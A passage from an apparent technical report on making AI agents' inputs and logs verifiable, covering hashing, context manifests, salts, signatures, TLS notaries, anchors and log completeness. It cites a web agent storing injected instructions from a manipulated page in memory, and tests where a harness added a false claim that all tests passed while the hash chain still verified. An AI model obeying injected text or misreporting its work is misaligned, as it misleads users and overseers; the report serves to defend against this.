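Brömme (2026), in *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class*, distinguishes two kinds of failure. If one object has several valid encodings, honest copies can fail the check, as in the payment notice. If several objects share one encoding, a party can commit to one and later present another. A rule that drops empty fields allows this, because a message with an empty "approver" field then hashes the same as a message without that field. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a set of protocols for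 networks of agents, how empty fields are treated depends on the data model in the implementation's programming language. *OpenAgenet* recommends tests across languages to settle such rules.

The hash should also leave out fields that don't affect the run. In *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, two training runs with identical behaviour got different hashes because the hash covered an annotation that had no effect on training. Hashing only the core fields solved the problem.

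Canonical encoding suits records and structured messages, but the harness should not apply it to a copy of what the model read. A tokenizer gives different tokens for 4820 and 4820.0, so a replay from the canonical version might start from the wrong context. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) presents a design for checking the answers of question-answering agents. The design uses canonical JSON for its event log but hashes the exact bytes of quoted passages.

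### From the messages to the context

The harness may shorten a document, summarise old turns or add notes that the agent wrote weeks ago. Suppose the supplier's invoice is nine pages and 21,000 characters long, with a warning on page seven that the supplier never changes its bank details by email. The harness passes on only the first 8,000 characters, which leaves out the warning. The agent then reads an email about a new account and pays the invoice into that account.

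The hash the supplier signed, 7c1e, covers all nine pages. An investigator who had only that hash might conclude that the agent had received the warning and ignored it. A hash of the assembled context would show that the warning never reached the model. But it cannot show that the rest of the text came from the supplier, because the operator assembled the context. The investigator needs both hashes and a way to trace the assembled context back to the supplier's nine pages.

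That link can be a manifest, a list of the parts of the context in order. Let *m<sub>k</sub>* be the original of part *k*, *f<sub>k</sub>* what the harness did to it, and *s<sub>k</sub>* = *f<sub>k</sub>*(*m<sub>k</sub>*) the text that went into the context. The context is then

*x* = tok(*T*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>n</sub>*)),

where *T* is the chat template and tok the tokenizer. The harness records the hashes of *x*, of every *m<sub>k</sub>* and of every *s<sub>k</sub>*, and describes every *f<sub>k</sub>*. The table shows four of the eight parts of such a context, with invented hashes.

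| Part | Original | What the harness did | Hash of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, 5b07 | used all of it | 5b07 |
| 3 | Supplier's invoice, 7c1e | kept characters 0 to 8,000 | 31ea |
| 4 | Monday's conversation, e2c9 | summarised it in model call 198 | 88d2 |
| 6 | Memory note, 0fd4 | used all of it, as written in call 64 | 0fd4 |

The verifier checks the full invoice against 7c1e, cuts out the first 8,000 characters and compares their hash with 31ea. After doing the same for the other parts, the verifier applies the template and tokenizer and compares the hash of the resulting tokens with the hash of *x*. The manifest must specify the unit in which it counts positions. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs* counts Unicode characters, so a verifier who counted bytes would misplace any cut after the first é.

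The verifier cannot recompute a summary by cutting text, but it can replay the model call that wrote the summary, here call 198, on Monday's conversation if the record of that call is complete. This check matters because summaries lose a lot of information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which summarisers kept on average only 17 per cent of the constraints users had set. It also cites a web agent that saved instructions from a manipulated product page to its memory and recalled them later on other websites. A hash of the later context would cover the saved instructions but not their origin, so the manifest has to point back to the call that saved them, and the operator has to keep the source for as long as they remain in memory.

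The same paper proposes a record format for harnesses and tests it on 240 runs, half of them with deliberately inserted faults. An automated search located the step that caused the fault in 98.3 per cent of the faulty runs when the records were complete, and in 48.3 per cent when they lacked the hashes and labels that link their parts. The test's designers chose both the faults and the record format, so the drop is stronger evidence of the links' value than the success rate is of how the search would perform on real incidents.

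Even a correct hash of *x* can omit data that affected the model's output. To save work, an inference server stores intermediate results for tokens it has already processed in a KV cache. In one study that the paper cites, cached results from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained the abandoned tokens. Rebuilding the cache removed every such failure. Replaying such a case on a fresh server would not reproduce the original decision, and the operator would appear to have falsified its record. The harness should therefore log the identifier of the server session and cache, or note that it is unknown if the provider hides it.

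### Checking that two agents hold the same history

Two agents in a long conversation can compare hashes before they continue. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a context consistency check in *AgentDID*, a system for authenticating agents. One agent hashes its full copy of the conversation and asks the other for a hash of its copy. The other agent hashes everything except that request, signs the result and returns it. If the two hashes differ, one of the agents has lost or changed something, perhaps because it restarted on another server. The first agent can also keep the signed reply to show which history the other acknowledged, in case they later disagree about it.

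The check covers only what both agents can access. The supplier's agent does not have access to the manufacturer's system prompt or database results, so it cannot hash the purchasing agent's whole context. A mismatch does not show which message differs, but if both sides store a running hash after every turn, they can use binary search to find the first difference among 1,000 turns in about ten comparisons.

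The signed hash check detects accidental loss of context well, but it does not prove what a dishonest agent's model read. An agent with its own key can save the agreed transcript, sign the transcript's hash and give its model something else. Xu and colleagues argue that a dishonest agent could pass with a different context only by forging a signature or finding two contexts with the same hash. This method requires neither, and their threat model includes compromised agents that misreport their state.

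### How much to put under one hash

A hash can cover one document, one model call or all the traffic in a period. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on a data centre's cables that hash all traffic in and out, so that inspectors could check compliance with an international agreement on AI.

In their example, each hash covers 150 network frames and each frame carries one output token. The first prompt produces a 120-token reply and the second a 70-token reply. The first hash covers the whole first reply and 30 tokens of the second. The second hash covers the other 40 tokens and 110 frames of later traffic. To check the 70-token reply, the verification facility has to reproduce all 300 frames, most of which belong to other people's conversations. If the operator has lost any of those frames, neither party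 can check the hash that covers them.

Hashing the input in smaller units takes more storage. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one hash per frame would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that sends out 200 million tokens a second. Hashing frames in groups of 150 would reduce that to about 1.3 petabytes. One hash a month would take up almost no space, but checking it would mean recomputing a month of work.

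A single company's agent produces far less data, so it can afford a hash for every part of every context. A Merkle tree then combines them into one commitment per call. With eight parts and leaf hashes *ℓ*<sub>1</sub> to *ℓ*<sub>8</sub>, the root is

H( H( H(*ℓ*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *ℓ*<sub>2</sub>) ‖ H(*ℓ*<sub>3</sub> ‖ *ℓ*<sub>4</sub>) ) ‖ *R* ),

where *R* is the combined hash of parts 5 to 8. To show that the invoice extract was part 3, the manufacturer discloses the extract, *ℓ*<sub>4</sub>, H(*ℓ*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *ℓ*<sub>2</sub>) and *R*. The three hashes take up 96 bytes, and the system prompt stays private. Replay still requires all eight parts, so the tree helps most in disputes about whether the agent received a particular document.

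The tree must commit to the number of leaves. When that number is not a power of two, Bindschaedler and colleagues duplicate the last leaf, so the lists *a*, *b*, *c* and *a*, *b*, *c*, *c* have the same root. This is harmless in their log because every event has its own sequence number. But in a tree of context parts without such numbers, an operator could claim that the model had read the last document twice.

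### Short content needs a random salt

When the manufacturer opens part 3, it also hands over *ℓ*<sub>4</sub>, the hash of the neighbouring part. Suppose part 4 is the result of a database lookup and consists of a nine-digit account number. There are only 10<sup>9</sup> such numbers to try. Cankaya and colleagues take 200 trillion hashes a second as the speed of one specialised chip. At that rate, the search takes

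10<sup>9</sup> / (2 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> seconds,

or five microseconds. The figure comes from Bitcoin mining, and they expect other inputs to be 10 to 100 times slower, but even then the search would take at most half a millisecond.

The random value *r* in the definition of a commitment, usually called a salt, makes this guessing impractical. With a 128-bit salt, an attacker who already suspects the right account number would have to try up to 2<sup>128</sup> salts to confirm it, which would take the same chip about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> years. Each part needs its own salt, because if the manufacturer used one salt throughout, disclosing it with the invoice would expose every other short entry to guessing.

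Fresh salts make it harder to trace a message through the log. An investigator using Zhou's procedure looks for an output hash that equals the next record's input hash, but commitments to the same text won't match if their salts differ. The sender can solve this by passing its salt with the message, so both sides record the same commitment. For short identifiers, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests keyed hashes, which use one secret key instead of many salts. Hashes of equal identifiers still match, but anyone who obtains the key can guess all the identifiers.

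Cankaya and colleagues recommend longer units instead. They estimate that one chip could recover meaningful text of fewer than seven tokens within a month, and advise hashing at least ten tokens together. That works for free text, but not for a 300-token form letter in which only the account number varies, because an attacker who knows the form has just 10<sup>9</sup> versions to try.

### What recording costs

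Hashing adds very little time to a model call. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain JSON log. Every hundredth event took longer because it closed a batch, which raised the 99th percentile to about 4 milliseconds, or 30 milliseconds when the system also prepared an anchor for a public blockchain. These tests used synthetic workloads, but a smaller test on real coding tasks showed the same pattern.

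Zhou's system signs each record and writes it to a database, which took 448 microseconds per record in a benchmark and 1.3 milliseconds in a working pipeline. Seven records and their checks added about 10 milliseconds to a 60-second run. Checking one record later takes 32.4 microseconds.

The original content takes up far more space than the hashes. If an agent makes 200 calls and adds 8 kilobytes of text each time, saving every context in full takes about 161 megabytes, because each context repeats the earlier ones. If the harness instead saves each part once and refers to it by its hash, the text takes 1.6 megabytes and the manifests' hashes take less than one more. Screenshots are the main exception, because they take much more space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that a thousand of them take up hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes. The harness has to keep the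 originals because it cannot fetch the earlier version of a web page that has changed.

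## Signing, timestamping and storing the commitments

After the harness hashes the parts of a context, the operator could still replace the whole list of commitments, because nobody else has seen it. To prevent this, the parties can sign the commitments and store a timestamp or a copy outside the operator's control.

### Who signs

Five parties could sign the hash of an input, and each signature leaves a different lie possible.

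| Signer | What the signature shows | Lie that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sender (the supplier) | The supplier's key signed this message | The supplier signs one message and sends another |
| Receiver (the manufacturer) | The manufacturer committed to this version | The manufacturer logs a message that nobody sent |
| Both | Both keys signed the same message | The two companies invent a message together |
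| Model provider | The provider vouches that its model received these tokens and returned this output | The provider ran a cheaper model, or the operator put invented text in the tokens |
| Outside notary | A named server returned these bytes in one session | The notary and the manufacturer invent a session together |

Signatures from both sides suit messages between companies, but they do not show what reached the model. The provider of a hosted model could supply that evidence by signing a hash of the tokens the model received, including any text the provider added. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for proving what an agent did without trusting its host, notes that providers would have to change their services to supply such proofs.

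In Figuera's *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that the agent calls does the signing. If the purchasing agent looks up an account in another company's database, the database service signs a receipt containing hashes of the query and the answer. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Figuera calls the service the receiver because it receives the agent's call, but the service is also the sender of the answer that the agent reads.

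The operator can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the service's key, but the service could still sign a false one as a favour. Figuera partly addresses this by comparing services. If a payment should have involved a database, a bank and an accounting system, and only one of them issued a receipt, that receipt is suspect. Creating a receipt is fast, with a median of 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, but services have little reason to issue them, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

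### When the source signs nothing

Most web pages and tool results, even pages sent over HTTPS, arrive without a signature that the operator could show to anyone else. In TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, the server proves its identity at the start, and the two sides then share secret keys that either could use to produce valid-looking data. The operator knows that the page came from the server but can't prove this to others with the transcript, because it could have written the transcript itself. *DSig* (2024), a system for fast signatures in data centres, calls this difference transferability. A signature can convince anyone who has the public key, while a shared-key check convinces only the other party to the connection.

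Few people sign their business email, but mail servers often sign it for them using a method called DKIM. The supplier's server hashes the body of the message, including attachments. It then signs that hash together with selected headers, such as the sender, subject and date, and adds the signature to the message. To check the signature, the manufacturer's server looks up the supplier's public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains.

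A valid DKIM signature would stop the manufacturer from inventing the message about the new bank account. It shows that the supplier's domain signed the message, but not which person wrote it, so an intruder using an employee's password would get a valid signature too. The signature covers only the headers it lists, and it doesn't cover the delivery address that the servers exchange separately. An optional length limit can also leave the end of the body unsigned. The harness has to keep the raw message, because a copy that the mail program has reformatted may fail the check. It should also save the public key, since the supplier may later remove it from the DNS.

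DKIM is by far the most widely used of the three methods described here, and Gmail and Yahoo have required it from bulk senders since 2024. Its keys vary in quality. *Mapping Quantum Threats* (2025), an inventory of systems that depend on vulnerable cryptography, notes that early deployments relied heavily on RSA keys of 1,024 or 2,048 bits.

In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing individual web requests and responses. The server chooses which parts to sign, such as the status code and certain headers, and lists them in an extra header. The signature covers the response body only if the server includes a hash of it, and covers the request only if the server includes parts of the request. If the request isn't covered, the manufacturer could present a genuine answer about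 one supplier as the answer to a query about another.

Signing is currently used mostly for requests to websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its requests so that websites can recognise it. An investigator needs signed responses, which few websites provide.

**TLS notaries.** With this method the source does not have to cooperate or even know. Grigor and colleagues use it in four steps:

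1. The operator's software and a notary jointly open a connection to the server. Each holds part of the secret keys, so neither can complete the session alone.
2. The server responds as usual, and only the operator can read the response.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript without having read it.
4. The operator later discloses the relevant parts, and the verifier checks them against the notary's signature and the server's identity.

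The operator can keep passwords and other secrets hidden in step 4. It can also use the same method with the model provider's server to get outside evidence of the request the harness submitted. This evidence covers more of what reached the model than any signature on the supplier's message does, but it doesn't cover text that the provider adds afterwards.

The notary's signature does not prove that the page was true or show what the harness did with it. An operator could open many sessions and disclose only the one it likes best. The verifier also has to trust that the notary did not help forge the transcript. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the notary's role among several organisations or running the notary inside secure hardware.

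Data size and delay limit notarisation, and both grow with each call because every request repeats the conversation so far. In tests, a public notary handled 4 KB of outgoing and 16 KB of incoming data per session, and a self-hosted one handled 64 KB each way. An agent that adds 8 KB to its context with every call would exceed the larger limit by its ninth call. With short messages to Claude Haiku 4.5, the first notarised exchange took 2.46 seconds, compared with 1.80 without a notary, and the 32nd took 6.61 seconds.

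A relay inside secure hardware is faster, adding 0 to 18 per cent to the time in the same tests. It fetches the page for the operator and attests to the result, but it handles the data unencrypted, so it suits public information such as exchange rates. *TrustedARI* (2026), a design for intermediaries that route agents' requests, rejects the notary method for this purpose because the intermediary would have to either see the plaintext or prove almost the whole exchange, with prohibitive overhead.

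TLS notaries are still far from routine business use. Grigor and colleagues built on TLSNotary, and their sample configuration specifies an alpha release of it.

### Pages that differ by visitor or change later

Suppose an intruder changed the bank details on the supplier's website on 2 March, the purchasing agent read the page on 3 March, and the supplier restored it on 5 March. An investigator who opens the page in May sees the correct details. The manufacturer's saved copy shows the false ones, but the manufacturer could have fabricated that copy.

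A notary's transcript would settle what the server returned to the agent. Without one, the investigator can look for a copy in a public web archive or ask the supplier for its backups. A match is good evidence that the manufacturer's copy is accurate, but a mismatch is only weak evidence against it, because websites vary their pages by country, login, browser and time, and some show automated agents a different page from the one people see. Having a second machine fetch every important page at the same moment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

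When the agent visits a web page, the harness should save the page along with the final address after any redirects, the request headers, the login used, and the location and time of the visit. It should keep both the raw response and the text it extracted. Many pages run scripts that fetch or assemble their text in the browser, so the words the model read may not appear in the raw response.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a proposed format for agent logs, includes a small signed statement for this purpose. In about 200 bytes, it records the address, the time, a hash of the page as the browser assembled it, and a hash of the scanning program. The statement is useful evidence about the page if an independent service runs the scanner, but it is only a signed claim by the manufacturer if the manufacturer runs it.

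If the manufacturer controls a database, the simplest precaution is to keep old versions of every entry. The investigator can then query the database as it stood at 09:14 on 3 March. To deceive the investigator, the manufacturer would have to falsify the database's history as well as the log.

### Why a hash chain in one party's hands is not enough

An operator can recompute a chain whose keys it holds, and it can also cut the chain short. If the manufacturer's log has 1,000 records and the last 30 are embarrassing, the manufacturer can delete them, and the remaining 970 will still form a valid chain.

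*BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a system that screens AI-generated plans for editing genomes. The paper acknowledges that the system's hash-chained log catches accidents and tampering by unprivileged users, but not a rewrite by the administrator, who controls both the log and the program that verifies it. The verifier therefore needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an outside source.

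Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on a log of 10,000 events. With a hash chain alone, their verifier caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed them at the last event, which no other event follows. When the researchers wrote a second, conflicting version of the log, the verifier caught all ten cases with an outside anchor and none without one.

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, showed how far a log can protect itself, and they published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. The logging machine shares a secret starting key *A*<sub>0</sub> with a trusted machine. For each entry *j*, it computes a check value over the hash chain with the current key *A<sub>j</sub>*, then replaces the key with

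*A*<sub>*j*+1</sub> = H("Increment Hash", *A<sub>j</sub>*)

and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only *A*<sub>501</sub>. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the intruder can't compute *A*<sub>500</sub> or any earlier key, and can't forge earlier entries. The intruder can delete some, but cannot write a valid entry directly after the cut, so the trusted machine will notice at the next contact.

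Schneier and Kelsey state that nothing protects entries written after a break-in, and that cryptography can reveal deletion but not prevent it. Preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, an investigator, attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason.

The scheme protects the manufacturer against intruders but gives the supplier little protection, because a dishonest manufacturer could keep a copy of *A*<sub>0</sub> and rewrite the whole log. The trusted machine also holds *A*<sub>0</sub> and could forge entries. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) criticise shared-key schemes of this type because they depend on a trusted server and don't let outsiders verify the log.

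Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record one another's latest hashes. If someone later rewrites one machine's log, its new hashes won't match those the other machines recorded. PeerReview later applied this idea by having machines include their latest hash in every message they send.

### Where to put the anchor

Four kinds of outside anchor are in common use.

| Anchor | What it does | What the verifier has to trust |
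|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Keeps the entries themselves and blocks changes until a set date | Whoever runs the storage |
| Timestamping authority | Signs the log's latest hash together with the time | The authority and its key |
| Transparency log | Adds the hash to a public, append-only Merkle tree | The log's operator and the witnesses who co-sign its root |
| Public blockchain | Stores the hash in a ledger that many computers maintain | That the blockchain keeps running and does not reverse old entries |

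Each of the last three receives only a hash, so the content stays private, but somebody else has to preserve it. An anchor also shows only the latest date on which the content could have been created. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* adds that the order of anchors on a blockchain may not match the order of events, because fees and network delays affect which transaction goes through first. It also notes that a compromised harness can suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute.

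Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 transactions on a test network to measure the cost of a blockchain anchor, then converted it to dollars at assumed prices. One anchor costs about $6.89 on Ethereum itself and a quarter of a cent on a layer-2 network, which bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum. The total depends on how many events each anchor covers. The table assumes 100,000 events at one per second.

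| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The interval between anchors matters because the operator, or an intruder, can still rewrite anything recorded since the last one. If the manufacturer anchors on the hour, it has 46 minutes to change the record made at 09:14. It could also claim a technical problem and delay the 10:00 anchor, so the supplier should check that anchors arrive on schedule.

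Bindschaedler and colleagues rate timestamping authorities and transparency logs as cheaper per event than a blockchain, but they didn't test either. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for internal audits, while a transparency log or timestamping authority may be better for two companies that have agreed on an auditor. They think a public blockchain is justified when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary, because it is the only option that doesn't require them to agree beforehand on where to put the commitment.

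That advantage is limited because the verifier still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the manufacturer. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to a document that the operator publishes elsewhere. A manufacturer that secretly anchored two different logs from two accounts could later present whichever one suited it. It could do the same with a timestamping authority, which will sign any hash it receives. The remedy is to tell the other side, before any dispute, where the anchors will appear and under what name. Companies that can put this in a contract can just as easily name a timestamping authority.

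The manufacturer and supplier may find it cheapest to anchor their logs with each other, by exchanging log hashes as in PeerReview. This would not protect their insurer if the two colluded, so the insurer could require them, as a condition of the policy, to anchor their logs with a third party.

### Stolen, replaced and revoked keys

A thief who copies the supplier's key can sign messages with any date on them, so a verifier needs the outside timestamp to determine which signatures still count. Under Figuera's rule, the verifier rejects a receipt if the public log accepted it at or after the time the key's owner revoked the key. Because a thief cannot backdate the log's acceptance of a receipt, the verifier uses that time and ignores the date inside the receipt, which the thief could have falsified.

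The rule leaves a gap between theft and revocation. Suppose a thief copies the key on 20 February and the supplier revokes it on 10 March. A message that the log accepted on 3 March passes the check even if the thief signed it. Letting the supplier backdate the revocation to 20 February would close the gap, but it would also let a supplier disown a genuine message by claiming that the key was stolen before the message was signed. The registry of keys should therefore record both the claimed date of the theft and the date the report arrived, and the investigator should judge the messages logged between those dates.

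Planned key replacement, or rotation, is easier. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), which proposes signatures for entries in AI search databases, has the owner create a new key, distribute its public half, start signing with it, optionally re-sign old entries over time, and finally remove the old public key. The last two steps are wrong for records kept as evidence. If the manufacturer re-signs a record from March, the new signature shows only that it stood by the record at the time of re-signing, and without the old public key nobody can check the original signature. *OpenAgenet* requires rotation to preserve whatever a verifier needs to check old signatures and to stop the old key from producing valid updates.

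Security also depends on where the private key is kept. BioFirewall's standard installation creates a development key in the same process as the screening program, so anyone who takes over that process can sign. When the system signs a document with this key, it includes a notice that it used a development key in the signed text, so nobody can remove the notice undetected. For real use, Mahaboob Ali and colleagues call for a key in a hardware module or managed store, a separate signing service, and a verifier that can't sign. An agent's harness needs the same separation, since a model deceived by an invoice may be able to run commands on the machine where the harness keeps its files.

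### When the algorithm itself weakens

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses, which gives operators a reason to plan for signatures that must hold for years. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed, so a record from 2024 is no safer than a new one. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed, backed the US government's call for a faster transition.

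Zhou's basic design and those of Figuera and Stone all sign with Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme. Ed25519 is not one of the post-quantum standards, so the announcement's assurance about them does not cover it. The announcement also does not indicate that anyone has broken Ed25519.

Old signatures can outlast their algorithm if somebody timestamps them again in time. The log-keeper

1. collects the record, its signature, its first timestamp, and the certificates and revocation lists that show the keys were valid,
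2. hashes the whole bundle with a hash function that is still sound, and
3. has a timestamping authority sign that hash and the current date with a newer algorithm.

If someone learns to forge Ed25519 signatures in 2029, a timestamp from January 2027 still shows that the supplier's signature existed two years earlier. A timestamp from 2030 would not help, because the bundle might already contain a forgery. The log-keeper can add a new timestamp whenever the newest algorithm begins to weaken. This takes little work, since one timestamp on a Merkle root can renew 100,000 records at once. Because the announcement does not name the algorithms, an operator cannot tell when its renewal is due and has good reason to renew its archive now.

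A weak hash function causes more trouble than a weak signature scheme. Adding a new timestamp to the old hash does not help if somebody can find a second document with the same hash. The log-keeper has to hash the original content again with a stronger function. Zhou's ledger stores only hashes, so its operator would have to ask every sender for the originals.

For new records, the operator can sign with two algorithms during the changeover. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) allows a second signature over the same bytes in extra fields. Older verification programs ignore these fields, while newer ones must reject a record whose second signature is incomplete. An attacker who has broken the first algorithm can still delete the second signature entirely and re-sign the chain. The verifier therefore needs a rule from outside the log, such as requiring both signatures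 on every record after 1 February 2027.

Choosing the second algorithm takes some care. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no production system was affected. Anthropic's separate work on ML-DSA has not produced a practical break, but it is a further reason not to rely on one kind of mathematical problem. ML-DSA depends on lattice problems, whereas SLH-DSA, another of the US post-quantum standards, depends only on hash functions. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes and an SLH-DSA signature at least 7,856, compared with 64 for Ed25519, so either would be much larger than Zhou's 250-byte records. An operator can save most of this space by signing one Merkle root per batch, although messages to outsiders still need their own signatures.

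### Where the IETF drafts stand

No standard yet exists for signed records of what agents do. Several authors have submitted Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can send to the IETF. A draft expires after six months unless it is renewed or replaced, and under its standard notice, readers should cite it only as "work in progress". Sahu's draft expires on 17 February 2027 and Stone's on 8 March. Both are intended for "Informational" status, so they would not become standards even if published. The IETF has published a general architecture for registering signed statements in transparency logs, as RFC 9943. In May 2026, Figuera found that no draft from the working group that produced it covered agents' tool calls.

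Sahu lists seven other proposed formats and acknowledges that they overlap. Many of them use hash chains, Ed25519 signatures and checks that work offline. Some add a transparency log, and one adds an independent custodian for the records. Sahu's own format links records by hashing the previous line exactly as written, including its signature and any unknown fields, while the others first convert the record to a standard encoding. A verifier can therefore check the links in Sahu's chain without having to reproduce an encoding.

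Neither Sahu's draft nor Stone's is enough to establish what an agent read. Sahu's receipts cover the action, the policy decision and the outcome. They have no field for a hash of the input, although an operator could include one in the action's parameters. Stone's log stores each tool's inputs and outputs, but each row's hash covers only seven other fields, such as the tool's name, the cost and the time. The manufacturer could therefore replace the supplier's answer in the log, and the log's own verification program would still report success.

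Stone deliberately leaves the content out of the row hash so that operators can remove passwords and shorten long outputs without breaking the chain. The row hash does not cover the script either, yet the draft calls a stored copy of a script "cryptographic proof of exactly what code ran". A salted hash of each input and output in the row would protect the content and still let operators redact it.

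The formats are also still changing. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, Stone changed how the program joins the fields before hashing, so a verifier that applies the wrong version will report an intact log as broken. An operator that adopts any of these formats should keep a copy of the draft and the verification program with the log, because the draft may have expired by the time someone needs to check a record.

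## Finding inputs the record leaves out

Suppose the supplier emailed its customers on 2 March, warning them not to act on any message about new bank details. The warning reached the purchasing agent's mailbox that afternoon, and the next morning the agent paid €48,200 into the new account. The manufacturer wants to blame the supplier, so its harness leaves the warning out of the log. Record 212 still contains the hash of record 211, every signature is valid, and the log matches an anchor made that evening.

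Signatures, hash chains and anchors protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed an entry since the harness wrote it. They can't test whether the log is complete, with an entry for every input, because they work only on entries that exist. An anchor would expose someone who later deleted record 212, but the warning was never recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues link their batches of events so that a missing batch leaves a broken pointer, but they accept that an event missing from inside a batch leaves no trace in the log. Zhou's chain auditability depth doesn't help either, because it counts only gaps that somebody has already noticed.

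Records also disappear by accident. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and adds the decision to a hash chain. When the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk, the service lost seven decisions it had already sent out, over five runs with forced crashes. Every chain still verified because the lost entries were the newest. When the service saved each entry before answering, it lost none in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault. On a laptop, it could handle about 58 decisions a second this way for one customer, which is plenty for a purchasing agent.

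A harness can follow the same rule by saving an input's hash before passing the input to the model. If the call then fails, the record will include an entry for an input the model never received, so an entry alone does not prove receipt. The rule also does not protect against the manufacturer in this example, because Shaw assumes that the operator is honest and that every call goes through the service.

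An entry can also contain too little to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) separates coverage (whether an action appears in the record) from fidelity (whether the record keeps enough to reconstruct it). An entry for a database lookup that leaves out the answer counts towards coverage, but it does not show what the agent read.

### Two histories with the same log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that signing cannot reveal inputs missing from the record. The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, and that independent parties accurately record whatever passes through them. It compares two possible histories of an agent that needs a person's approval for every email it sends.

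1. In one history, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with approval, and logs them. The claim "every email had approval" is true.
2. In the other, the agent also sends email *c* without approval and does not log it. The claim is false.
3. The log contains *a* and *b* in both histories. Its signatures, hash chain and anchors can also be identical, because the agent computes them from the same entries.
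4. An auditor who reads only this log has to give the same verdict in both cases. "True" would be wrong in the second history, and "false" would be wrong in the first.

The auditor can only answer that the log does not settle the matter. For claims that every action in a given period met a policy, the paper therefore uses three verdicts:

- *contradicted*, if reliable records show an action that broke the policy;
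- *supported*, if there is evidence that the records captured every action, and each action met the policy;
- *undecidable* in all other cases, with the auditor naming the record that is missing.

When the violation is the absence of something, such as an approval, the auditor also needs a complete log of approvals. In one of the paper's invented cases, a server has lost its approval log for the hour in question. The approval may have existed, so the verdict is "undecidable". In another, an agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway lists four. The fourth has no approval, but a person may have sent it from the same account, so the verdict on it is also "undecidable".

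### Why "never received" is harder to support

The argument applies to inputs as well as actions. An investigator needs one reliable copy of a context containing the supplier's invoice to support the claim that the agent received it, but the claim that the agent never received the warning covers every context in the period.

| Claim | What supports it | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent received document Y | One reliable context containing Y | Every context in the period, none containing Y, and evidence that there were no others |
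| The agent never received document X | Every context in the period, none containing X, and evidence that there were no others | One reliable context containing X |

The assumption that the audited party never invents entries is reasonable in the paper's email example, because a company has little reason to invent a violation of its own policy. But it does have a reason to invent inputs, since a fake message can excuse a bad payment. So the manufacturer's own log is weak evidence even that the agent received Y, unless the supplier or the model provider also confirms the content.

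The parties also have to agree on what "received" means. A signed acknowledgement from the manufacturer's mail server would contradict the claim that the company never got the warning, but it would not show that the model did, because the harness may have left the message unread in the mailbox. If the harness gave the model a one-sentence summary, a search of the contexts for the warning's exact text or hash would find nothing. Such a search can support only the claim that the model never received an exact copy.

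### What readers of a single log notice

A "never received" claim needs a second log to support it, and agent software rarely keeps one. *Hearsay* reports that thirteen of the sixteen frameworks it audited keep no record that an outsider could check. In the other three, the harness writes its own append-only log, and one of these logs has a checksum. A language model made these judgements from the source code, citing files and line numbers. A model from another company gave the same result for fifteen of the sixteen, and neither model found a framework with an independent log. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

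The 28 runs with false records used a coding harness called aider. In 14 of them, the harness left the model's reply out of its record. In the other 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, which reported that all the tests had passed. The harness's hash chain still verified every time.

A careful reader might still notice that something is wrong. To test this, the researchers made one change to each of 115 records from coding tasks by removing, rewriting or inventing a passage. They refined the changes until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copy when shown it beside the original. Three models and a panel of twenty people then read the copies one at a time.

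| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean copies called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
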